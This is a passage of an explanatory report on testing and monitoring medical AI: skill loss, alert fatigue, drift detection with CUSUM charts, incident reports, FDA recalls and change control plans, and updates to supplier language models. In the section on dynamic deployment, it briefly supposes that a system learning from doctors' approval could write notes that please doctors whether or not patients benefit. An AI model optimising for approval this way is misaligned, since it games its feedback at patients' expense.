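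The timing of a test affects what it measures. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved 12 fraction problems, with about half of the people using GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The people who had used it did worse and were less persistent. They had practised less, but losing the tool may also have annoyed them or disrupted their work. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also tested people immediately after the AI was removed and found no harm, but its follow-up questions were about the task they had just done. Its researchers caution that the result does not show lasting skill. A second test some weeks later would help to distinguish a brief disruption from a lasting loss.

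A stronger design randomises users, gives one group the algorithm for several months and then tests both groups without it. Suppose endoscopists in both groups find adenomas in 28% of patients at the start. Six months later, the control group finds them in 30% because of practice, while the algorithm group finds them in 26% with the algorithm switched off. A before-and-after comparison of the algorithm group would show a loss of 2 percentage points, but a comparison with the control group shows a loss of 4.

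Such a trial needs about 810 colonoscopies per arm to detect a fall from 28% to 22% with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, if every result is independent. With 40 colonoscopies per endoscopist and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1.78, so each arm needs about 1,450 colonoscopies by 37 endoscopists. If switching off the software would put patients at risk, evaluators can test skill on recorded examinations instead, though people may concentrate harder in a test than at work.

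### Alert fatigue, extra procedures and harm to one group

Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many false alarms that they start to ignore true ones, which can happen even while the model stays accurate. Fosset and colleagues point out that a tool may stop helping because clinicians have changed how they work and no longer act on its alerts.

Fatigue can also change which operating threshold is best. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 patients have the condition. The middle threshold gives 114 alarms, 16 of them true, and the high threshold gives 41, 12 of them true. If nurses act on 90% of alarms, they respond to about 14 true ones at the middle threshold and 11 at the high one. But if the larger number of alarms wears them down until they act on only half, they respond to just eight true ones at the middle threshold, and the high threshold becomes the better choice. A two-week pilot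 would probably end before that happened, so its results would favour the middle threshold.

If an algorithm leads to extra tests or treatment, evaluators should calculate what the extra procedures achieved. Suppose each arm of a trial has 1,000 patients. Doctors in the control arm do 50 biopsies and find 20 cancers, while those with the algorithm do 80 and find 22. The average number of biopsies per cancer rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, but the 30 extra biopsies find just two more cancers, or one for every 15 biopsies.

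An algorithm can improve the average outcome while harming a small group. Suppose 5% of patients have a bad outcome without the algorithm. With it, the rate falls to 4.5% for nine-tenths of patients but rises to 7% for the rest, perhaps because they speak a language it handles badly. The overall rate improves to 4.75%. Even in a trial with 10,000 patients per arm, the smaller group has only 1,000 per arm, and the 95% confidence interval for its increase runs from −0.1 to +4.1 percentage points. To confirm the harm, the trial would have to include a larger share of that group than the population does.

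### A plan for recording harms

Before the trial, the evaluators list the plausible harms with the help of people who will use the system and people it will affect. They then give each harm a measure and a threshold that triggers a review. They usually have to choose the thresholds themselves. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews and found little standardisation of action thresholds or of checks on subgroups. A plan for software that looks for tumours on chest X-rays might look like this:

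| Harm | Measure | Result that triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Tumours missed on test images that the software wrongly clears | 10 percentage points more than without the software |
| Loss of skill | Tumours found with the software off, after six months | 5 points fewer than in the control arm |
| Alert fatigue | Share of alerts that radiologists open | Below 80% in any month |
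| Extra procedures | Biopsies per additional cancer found | More than 10 |
| Harm to one group | Missed tumours by age, sex and hospital | 3 points more than in the control arm |

These figures are only illustrations. A hospital that could quickly arrange a second reading might tolerate more missed tumours than one that could not.

Evaluators should record harms in both arms, in the same way and over the same period. Twelve delayed diagnoses in the algorithm arm are less alarming if the control arm had 15. If staff report problems only when the software is involved, the comparison will be biased against it. Some measures, such as the number of alerts opened, have no equivalent in the control arm, so evaluators have to judge them against the threshold alone.

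Checking for many harms, like testing multiple endpoints, makes false positives more likely. Requiring much stronger evidence for each harm would reduce that risk but miss real harms, so it is usually better to treat a crossed threshold as a reason to investigate. The evaluators should also ask staff in both arms an open question about what has gone wrong, because no list made in advance will be complete. Adverse-event reporting can reveal further unexpected harms after the trial.

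## Monitoring performance and harm after deployment

Surveillance, the fourth phase, lasts as long as people use the system. A trial tests one version over a limited period. Afterwards, the patients, staff, equipment and record-keeping can change, and harms too rare for the trial to detect may appear.

### Performance, outcomes and causes

Fosset and colleagues divide the evaluation of a deployed model into three activities. Performance monitoring tracks the model and its use, including accuracy, calibration, incoming data, the number of alerts and results in subgroups. Outcome monitoring, which they call clinical impact monitoring, tracks what happens to the people exposed to the model, such as deaths and length of stay. The third activity is producing causal evidence by running a trial or an analysis that estimates what would have happened without the model.

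A hospital that monitored only performance or only harm could easily be misled. Alert fatigue can eliminate a sepsis model's benefit without affecting its accuracy. Accuracy can also fall without hurting anyone if doctors already override the alerts that have become unreliable.

Outcome monitoring would detect a loss of benefit, but often late and without showing the cause. Suppose the death rate from sepsis rises from 10% to 12% in the year after launch. The model may be doing harm, or the hospital may have started taking sicker patients from a nearby hospital that closed its intensive care unit. Only a comparison with similar patients treated without the model can separate these explanations, and a trial that makes this comparison is too slow and expensive to give early warning.

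Few studies show how well monitoring after deployment works in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found only 18 empirical studies of medical AI after development, and few of them monitored a system in live use. Most of the direct evidence came from radiology and from rich countries.

### What to record and when to pause

For every case, the monitoring team needs a record of the time, the model version, the inputs, the output, who saw the output and what they did next. The team needs the version to tell whether a drop in accuracy followed an update, and the staff's response to tell whether patients did badly because the alerts were wrong or because staff ignored them.

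The team then has to find out what was true in each case. This takes days for sepsis, but it can take two years for a cancer that screening missed, as in the Swedish mammography trial. A fault that a code scanner missed may stay hidden until the program crashes.

Patients the model did not flag are the hardest to check, because often nobody looks at them again. Suppose 100 patients have a condition and the model flags 70 of them. Doctors examine everyone flagged and confirm all 70, but they discover only 15 of the 30 missed cases. From these records, the team would calculate that the model caught 70 of 85 cases, a sensitivity of 82% instead of the true 70%. To correct for this, the team can examine a random sample of unflagged patients.

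Those monitoring the algorithm should decide before launch which subgroups to follow, starting with any that had worse results in earlier tests. Subgroups are commonly defined by age, sex, language, site and type of equipment.

Fosset and colleagues recommend an oversight team with a clinician, an engineer or data scientist, a statistician, a specialist in regulation and a patient or community representative. Each warning should go to someone who can act on it. A plan for a model that runs on 250 patients a week, about five of whom have the condition, might look like this (the limits are illustrative):

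| Measure | Available after | Who gets the warning | Limit and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases without an output | Minutes | Engineer on call | Over 5% in a day: pause |
| Missing or unusual inputs | A week | Data scientist | Unlikely to be chance: investigate |
| Alerts that staff act on | A month | Senior nurse | Below 80%: interview staff |
| Sensitivity | Months | Statistician and clinician | Chart crosses its limit: review, pause if confirmed |
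| Serious harm after a wrong output | Days | Clinician | One case: review within a day |

A hospital can pause an algorithm for only some patients. In an example from Fosset and colleagues, a sepsis model's calibration worsens in patients aged 70 or over three months after launch. The hospital switches off alerts for that age group and finds that a workflow change had altered the timing of an input. It corrects the model and tests it silently before switching the alerts back on. Staff may have come to rely on the tool, so the plan should also specify who will do the extra checking during a pause.

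Fosset and colleagues propose new trials for the more serious problems found in monitoring. If calibration drifted within agreed limits and patients seemed unaffected, they would keep monitoring. If accuracy fell in a way that might harm patients, they would run a trial that measured both the corrected model's performance and patients' outcomes. After a major failure, or a change in the definition of the disease, they would stop using the model until a full trial had shown that it helped. Hospitals would have to set most of the limits themselves.

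### Changed inputs and falling performance

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for falls in performance. A test for changed inputs starts from the hypothesis that patients' characteristics have the same distribution now as before launch. A test for falling performance starts from the hypothesis that

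M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

where M₀ is the model's performance before launch, M₁ is its performance now, and τ is the largest loss that the hospital considers acceptable.

The input test is much faster because it uses every patient, sick or healthy, and doesn't require knowing the outcome. Suppose 10% of patients normally lack a certain blood test. If 40 of the 250 patients in one week lack it, instead of the expected 25, the difference is about three standard errors, so the team has good reason to look for a cause after one week.

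A change in inputs may not matter. With 100,000 patients in each period, a three-month shift in average age would typically be statistically significant, but few models would perform noticeably worse because of it. The input test can also miss a serious problem such as concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. For example, if a new virus produces the same symptoms and blood results as the disease the model predicts, the inputs may look the same as before while many more of the alarms are false. An input warning is therefore a reason to investigate the model, which may need to be paused if a fall in performance is confirmed.

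Performance tests need confirmed outcomes, which are often scarce. Dolin and colleagues discuss using substitutes, such as billing codes, laboratory results or an earlier outcome, but these can be wrong or become less reliable over time. They also suggest choosing the most informative cases for experts to check. If those are the cases where the model is least certain, it will probably make more errors on them than on ordinary patients, so the team cannot use the raw error rate from these cases to estimate overall performance.

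### How long it takes to detect a fall

Suppose a model must catch 80% of cases, and its sensitivity has dropped to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the team needs

n = [1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 137

confirmed cases. At five cases a week, that takes about 27 weeks. In that time, the model will miss about 14 more patients than it would have at 80%.

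A one-sided test, which can detect only a fall, needs about 109 cases, or 22 weeks. Detecting a fall to 75% with the original two-sided test would take 528 cases, or about two years. The formula also treats 80% as a fixed standard. If the 80% is an estimate from an earlier period, the team needs about 290 cases from each period, because the earlier figure is uncertain too.

Detecting the same fall in a subgroup takes even longer. If a fifth of the cases come from patients who speak another language, the team gets one such case a week and would need more than two and a half years. For small groups, a hospital will usually have to pool data with other hospitals or review individual cases.

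A team that waits 27 weeks to run a single test will be slow to notice a serious failure. But if it runs an ordinary test every week, false alarms will accumulate, as they do when researchers repeatedly check the results of a trial. Sequential tests account for this repeated checking. One of the simplest is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which keeps a running total of evidence that performance has fallen.

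Each confirmed case changes the total by the logarithm of the ratio between the result's probability at 70% sensitivity and its probability at 80%. This is ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 for a case the model missed and ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13 for a case it caught. These values are roughly in the ratio 3 to −1, so the team can add 3 points for each miss and subtract 1 for each catch, never letting the total go below zero. The average change at 80% sensitivity is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 points per case, so the total tends to stay low, while at 70% it is +0.2, so the total tends to climb until it reaches the alarm limit.

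The next table shows the trade-off between false alarms and delay for different limits, assuming five confirmed cases a week and a total that starts from zero.

| Alarm limit | Average time to a false alarm at 80% sensitivity | Average time to detect a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 15 points | 46 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 20 points | 111 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 25 points | 248 weeks | 19 weeks |

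With a limit of 20 points, the team would detect the fall after an average of 14 weeks and would get a false alarm about every two years. Some falls would take much longer than average to detect. Ten such charts for different subgroups or measures would together produce a false alarm about every 11 weeks if each received five cases a week. A low limit makes sense when a false alarm leads only to an hour's review of recent cases, and a higher one when it means switching off a useful system. Any delay in confirming the outcomes adds to every figure in the last column.

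### When a useful alert makes its model look worse

These tests can also raise an alarm because doctors are preventing what the model predicts, as in the earlier blood pressure example. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 80 of them and 90 others. Doctors treat many of the flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 80 deteriorations.

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Doctors act on alerts |
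|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alerts that look right | 47% | 24% |

A CUSUM chart would probably raise an alarm, although the model is unchanged and 40 patients are better off. If doctors later started ignoring the alerts, sensitivity would return to 80% and the alarms would stop as the benefit disappeared. The log of staff responses helps the team recognise both situations. Retraining on the new records would make matters worse, because the model might learn that the patients doctors saved had been at low risk.

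Fosset and colleagues recommend statistical methods that account for the treatment. One of them, inverse probability weighting, uses untreated patients to represent similar patients whom doctors treated. Suppose that, in the example, 100 of the 170 flagged patients looked severely ill and doctors treated 80 of them. Of the 20 they left untreated, 12 deteriorated. Since only one in five of the patients who looked severely ill went untreated, each of the 12 counts five times, giving 60. Doctors treated half of the 70 milder patients, and 10 of the 35 they left untreated deteriorated. Each of these 10 counts twice, giving 20. In total, an estimated 80 flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment, which brings sensitivity back to 80%.

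Like other estimates from ordinary records, this one can be wrong if doctors had unrecorded reasons for their choices. The method also becomes unreliable when doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags. If they treated 99 of 100 severely ill patients, the estimate for the whole group would depend on the one untreated patient. Fosset and colleagues use a version of the method for repeated decisions, since each treatment changes the readings the model uses for its next prediction.

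A hospital could avoid these problems by hiding the alerts for a small random share of patients. The alerts would not influence those patients' care, so the hospital could measure the model's accuracy without that effect. It could also compare outcomes between the two groups to see whether the alerts still helped. This would be a small permanent trial, so the same ethical limits apply.

### Incident reports and recalls

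A hospital's monitoring covers only its own patients, so regulators rely largely on incident reports to find rare harms across many hospitals. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals must also report some incidents, while doctors and patients report voluntarily. The FDA collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

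Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to AI devices. Two products accounted for 63% of them: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. They write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but in their table the four most reported product types account for only 82%. Either way, the database contained almost nothing about most AI devices. About a third of the reports lacked the date of the event, and none gave its location. Two reports concerned deaths, but both indicated that the device was not to blame.

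Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. A navigation system for sinus surgery was the subject of eight reports in about three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 in the following four years. The reports were unconfirmed, and the company that now owns the system says there is no credible evidence that it or its AI caused any injury. The rise could also reflect more operations or greater willingness to report. Nobody can calculate the rate of harm before and after the change without knowing how often surgeons used the system.

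Recalls are better evidence of a fault because a company or the FDA has concluded that something needs correcting. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* explains that a recall may mean only a software fix. Two studies linked recalls to AI devices: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

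| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recalls within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after authorisation |
| Most common problem | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109 of 182 recalls) | Problems with use (12 of 43 recalled devices) |

In the last row, Lee and colleagues used the causes that manufacturers gave for the recalls, whereas Ren and colleagues counted problems that anyone had reported about the recalled devices, which may not have led to the recalls.

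Many of the devices were new, so early recalls were bound to be overrepresented. After allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. About two-fifths of the devices recalled in the first five years therefore had their first recall in year one, which supports watching a new system most closely at the start.

Both studies suggest that devices without published clinical tests are recalled more often. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. The evidence was weak, however, after adjustment for other characteristics. Missing information about such a study was then associated with a 39% higher rate of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Whether the product included hardware mattered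 more. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of products combining software with a device were recalled, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software. Some of those recalls may have been unrelated to an algorithm.

The low figure for stand-alone software may also mean that people seldom report its errors. Hardian Health, a consultancy that sells regulatory advice, found no adverse event reports or recalls for 244 stand-alone AI devices, including programs that look for cancer. That count is slightly too low, because the table in Babic and colleagues' study lists two reports for one of the product types. Even with those included, the count is implausibly low, since a program with 90% sensitivity that reads the scans of 100,000 people, 500 of whom have cancer, will miss about 50 cancers.

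Babic and colleagues explain why such errors are rarely reported. A model that gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease may be working correctly, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients with that score have the disease, the model is badly miscalibrated, but no single case would reveal this. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and no rule requires them to report that. A doctor who discovers a tumour a year after a scan may not know that software read the scan.

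The number of reports therefore depends heavily on who takes the trouble to report. Hardian Health notes that the maker of one radiotherapy-planning program reported small issues more than 90 times, none of which led to a recall. Penalising companies for high counts would discourage the most careful ones from reporting. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, concludes that such reports do not reliably show how often harm occurs. They can still reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to measure.

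Registries that collect results from routine use could supply the missing denominators. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) describe ASSESS-AI, a registry the American College of Radiology launched to track how imaging software performs in use. They also found that most regulators' databases do not label devices as AI, so finding the relevant reports takes a lot of manual work.

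It is unclear how many manufacturers measure performance after release. Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health care tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They cite a 2024 review in which Muralidharan and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices and found a prospective study for surveillance after release in 62 of them (9.0%). The review therefore measured what the summaries disclose, and some of the other manufacturers may monitor their products without mentioning it there. A hospital choosing between products cannot tell which are monitored unless it asks.

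## Deciding what to test again after an update

When monitoring shows that a model is failing, the usual remedy is a new version, which the earlier trials did not test. Repeating every phase after each update could take longer than the version stays in use, but skipping them all would mean relying on evidence about a different product.

### Are trials too slow for algorithms?

Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to predictive AI. A trial often takes several years from design to publication, and by then developers may have replaced the model. Definitions and medical practice also change. In 2016, new international guidelines redefined sepsis in terms of organ dysfunction. They write that a trial spanning such a change would face "catastrophic confounding". They also object that trials have a fixed design while some models keep learning, and that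 a result from one hospital may not hold in another.

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. A new definition reaches both arms of a randomised trial at the same time, so it does not bias the comparison, though the result may become less relevant. Researchers can also apply the original definition to every patient. Few models in clinics learn continuously. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, write that developers typically freeze a model before deployment and rarely update it afterwards. Poor transfer between hospitals affects every kind of study, and is a reason to run trials in more places.

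The delay is a more serious problem. A trial can estimate the value of a kind of support, not just of one version, so its result can still apply to later versions that work in a similar way. For example, a later version of the Swedish mammography software would probably save radiologists a similar amount of reading if it ranked images by risk at least as well. The result cannot be assumed to apply when a new version works very differently. A company that relied on METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, would probably have been wrong within a year.

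Trials can also finish sooner if they measure their endpoint sooner. Suppose a trial needs 21,600 patients and its hospitals enrol 2,000 a week. Enrolment takes 11 weeks, so the trial could finish in 13 weeks if it followed patients for 14 days, like the Kenyan one. It would take more than two years if it used a two-year endpoint, like the Swedish one. However, a short follow-up misses benefits and harms that take longer to appear.

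Frequent updates also make measurement more important. If each update has a 5% chance of making outcomes worse, a product updated four times a year has a 19% chance of at least one harmful update within a year and a 46% chance within three years. Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, so such an update could easily go unnoticed.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Fosset and colleagues still want trials before deployment for new or high-risk models. They would let only low-risk, externally validated models with stable performance go straight from a pilot to monitoring. Deciding what to do about later versions is harder.

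### Change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get specific changes authorised in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that a plan have three parts: a list of the changes, the methods and pass marks for testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

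If the plan lists a change the manufacturer wants to make to the device, the manufacturer runs the planned tests and, if the new version passes, releases it without a new application. The ordinary rules apply to changes the plan does not list. If the manufacturer cannot carry out the tests as planned, even a listed change will probably need a new application.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company may retrain an intensive care monitor to reduce false alarms, as planned, but needs a new application to advertise that the retrained model can also predict a crisis before it begins. In another, software that examines skin lesions may run on more smartphones if their cameras meet the planned specification, but the company needs a new application to use a heat-sensing camera or offer a version for patients. In a third, retrained ventilator software needs a new application if the company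 had to judge its answers against a different standard from the one in the plan.

When updates are frequent, it matters whether each new version is compared with the previous one or with the original. Suppose a model starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and each new version may be up to two percentage points worse than the last. Five updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass, and sensitivity would fall to 82.5%. If each version is compared with the original instead, the second update fails. The FDA's monitor example uses the original device for this or a similar reason. A real update to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease, combined the two approaches. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and be non-inferior to the previous version in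 subgroups.

These plans mostly repeat digital testing. Of the FDA's six example devices, only the ventilator software has to pass a check against patients' outcomes. A new version could therefore meet every target and still help patients less than the old one because staff respond to it differently.

Plans are also still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* adds that developers of innovative products often cannot foresee the changes they will need. It also reports that the cost of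 reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell models that never change, which leaves drift uncorrected.

### Adaptive platform trials

An adaptive platform trial tests several versions under one protocol, with rules for adding and dropping them. It might begin by randomising patients to version 1.0 or usual care. When version 1.1 passes its digital and silent tests, it joins as a third arm. At planned interim analyses, the researchers drop any version that is doing harm or the developer has retired, while the usual-care arm continues.

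The analysis has to allow for changes over time, as in a stepped-wedge trial, so researchers should compare each version only with control patients who enrolled while that version was in the trial.

Platform trials still need many patients. In the earlier example, detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5% took about 10,800 patients per arm. With 1,000 patients a week divided among three arms, that takes 32 weeks. If the developer replaces each version after 13 weeks, each arm will have only about 4,300 patients, enough to detect a fall to about 1.2% but not to 1.5%. The researchers could instead pool the versions and compare "the current version" with usual care, which would take 22 weeks. The result would be an average over the versions used, which is useful only if they provide similar kinds of support.

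Sometimes a developer replaces the model for everyone partway through a trial. Fosset and colleagues describe a model that starts as version 1.0 in January and gets an update in June. A comparison of deaths before and after June would mix the effect of the update with the effects of seasonal illness and other changes. They suggest the parametric g-formula, which uses a statistical model of how patients' conditions and outcomes develop to estimate what would have happened if version 1.0 had stayed in use. The estimate depends on that statistical model being right. If version 1.0 is still safe to use, randomising patients between the two versions for a few months requires fewer assumptions.

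The new version should pass its own tests before it enters the trial. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of adaptive trials and other designs, warns that an unvalidated update may put patients at risk.

### Dynamic deployment

Rosenthal and colleagues go further for language models. They propose "dynamic deployment", in which a system keeps changing while people use it. They would evaluate the whole system, including its users, its interface and the process for updating it. A hospital would collect feedback such as readmission rates, the time doctors spend on each note and experts' reviews of the output. In response, it could retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, train the users or switch to another supplier's model.

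A randomised trial can compare a system that receives updates with usual care. This would estimate the combined benefit of the system and its updates, but it would not show which updates helped or whether the next one will.

Rosenthal and colleagues cite as a precedent early drug trials that use each patient's result to choose the next patient's dose. The parallel is only partial, because the drug stays the same throughout those trials. In dynamic deployment, the data from early patients may describe an earlier version of the system.

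A system that learns from doctors' approval may learn to write notes that doctors like, whether or not patients benefit. Rosenthal and colleagues emphasise patient outcomes as feedback but acknowledge that these may be the hardest to collect. They expect less benefit for predictable tasks such as diagnosis from images, and think the risks may be too high for surgical robots or systems that act without human supervision.

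### A sepsis model and a seven-day test

In the hypothetical sepsis example from Fosset and colleagues, the hospital has paused alerts for patients aged 70 or over, after a workflow change altered the timing of an input and upset the model's calibration. The update then takes three steps:

1. Engineers recalibrate the model and confirm that the change is within the limits set in advance.
2. They check the new version, 1.1, for fairness and run it silently for seven days.
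3. Version 1.1 replaces version 1.0, and the team checks calibration every week.

The cause deserves more attention than it gets in this example. If the input now arrives late, correcting the timing may be better than recalibrating the model, because a recalibrated model could go wrong when the workflow changes again. In the Toronto kidney trial, correcting the image format fixed most of the problem.

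A week is enough to find many technical faults. Suppose the model runs on 250 patients a week, of whom 100 are 70 or older, and three of those 100 develop sepsis. If version 1.1 produces an output for all 250, the upper limit for its failure rate is 1.2% by the rule of three. The engineers can also check that the inputs arrive on time and that the number of alerts the model would have sent is reasonable.

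But three cases provide little evidence about accuracy. A model that catches only half of sepsis cases has a 12.5% chance of catching all three. Calibration is almost as hard to check. Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 3% for the 100 older patients, but their true risk is 6%. If the team rejects the model when seven or more of them develop sepsis, it will wrongly reject a well-calibrated model about 3% of the time, but it will detect this twofold error only 39% of the time.

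To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points, the hospital would need about 61 cases in older patients, which would take 20 weeks of silent running to collect. It could shorten the wait by pooling results with other hospitals that have the same fault, or by testing version 1.1 on records made since the workflow changed, as long as the engineers did not use them to recalibrate it. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes silent tests of 12 models at Stanford, recommends basing the final decision to deploy on performance in the silent trial. A week at one hospital is too short for that unless the condition is much more common.

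Waiting could also harm older patients, because they go without alerts that may have been helping them. After the technical checks, the hospital could turn the alerts back on for a random half of the older patients and keep measuring accuracy in the other half. Silent testing, however long it lasts, would not show whether doctors still trust the alerts after the pause.

### Matching the tests to the change

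The middle column of the next table is a matter of judgement. The last column summarises US rules for medical devices.

| Change | Tests to repeat (judgement) | New application to the FDA (rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Digital testing on recent cases, including subgroups; a short silent trial | Not if an authorised plan covers it and the model passes; otherwise, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
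| New operating threshold | Digital testing, with a count of alerts; a supervised pilot if the number changes a lot | Same as for recalibration |
| New model, same use | Digital testing, external validation, tests with users and a silent trial; a field trial if the risk is high or the model works very differently | Same as for recalibration, though a plan is less likely to cover it |
| New use | All phases, with a field trial unless the risk is low | Yes, if the intended use changes; a plan cannot cover this |

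The last column also requires some judgement, because the manufacturer has to decide whether a change is significant. A software company that updates its own fault-finding program usually has only the middle column as guidance.

Evaluators can judge the size of an update better by how often the old and new versions disagree on the same cases than by how much code changed. A new threshold may be a single number, but it can double the alerts. If the versions disagree on 30 of 1,000 cases, experts can review all 30. If they disagree on 200, evaluators should treat the update as a new model, even if its accuracy is the same. Two versions that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, if each is wrong on a different 100. Users who had learned where the old version went wrong would then be unprepared for the new one's errors.

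### When a supplier changes the language model

Many products use a language model run by another company, which can change the model while the product's own code stays the same. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) therefore recommends regression tests, which repeat the same checks to see whether behaviour has changed. Existing US quality rules fit this situation badly. They require new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, but generative AI may drift without any distinct change (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

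In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on this problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not propose any change in policy. The options for controlling changes range from a record in the manufacturer's own files to FDA authorisation before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Another idea is a voluntary file in which the supplier would give the FDA confidential information about its model, including commitments to announce updates. The file would not authorise the model for any use, so the device's manufacturer would still have to show that the device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

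In the meantime, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that sells regulatory services, advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed model version and notice of changes with the supplier. It also suggests repeating a performance test every night in case the supplier changes the model without notice.

Such a test can be fast because the correct answers are already known. Suppose a manufacturer keeps 500 private test cases, and the unchanged model gets between 445 and 455 right each night. A score of 425 would be a clear warning the next morning, whereas a similar fall in accuracy among patients might take months to confirm. The manufacturer should also compare individual answers, since a new model could get 450 right but fail on more of the dangerous cases.

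When the supplier announces a new version, the manufacturer can run it silently alongside the old one, review the cases where their outputs differ, and then release it to a few users before the rest. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version available in the meantime. Otherwise, the manufacturer cannot go back if the new version fails, so it needs a plan for running the service without the model.

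Rosenthal and colleagues list a switch to another supplier alongside smaller adjustments such as changing the interface. For testing purposes, such a switch is closer to a new model. The first study at Penda Health, for example, would not show how its clinicians would respond if another company's model generated the signals.

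## Why trials and monitoring are rare, and who can require them

A test can be repeated after an update only if someone ran it before, but most medical AI sold in the United States has no public record of a trial.

### The count of 1,357 devices

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

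| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on a patient-centred outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

A trial counted as patient-centred if its primary endpoint was something like death, a stroke, quality of life or the ability to live independently. Of the other 31 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another surrogate, and three measured processes such as workflow.

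To find the trials, the researchers took registration numbers from the FDA's summary page for each device and looked for papers that cited those numbers. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and companies alongside words such as "mortality".

This method probably missed many trials because it relies heavily on the FDA's page giving a trial's registration number. The page is unlikely to include that number if the trial was run after clearance. None of the 34 trials was run entirely in one country outside the United States, although the Swedish MASAI trial tested mammography software that has FDA clearance. Some summary pages were not fully accessible, and companies may have unpublished studies. The method also overcounted slightly, because the researchers' own table lists four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective.

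Three is therefore a minimum. But even if the search found only one in ten of the devices with such a trial, the true number would be 30, or about 2%. A better objection is that not every device needs one. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, and some radiology software only sharpens images or takes measurements. Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, so their count cannot show that such trials are rarer for AI.

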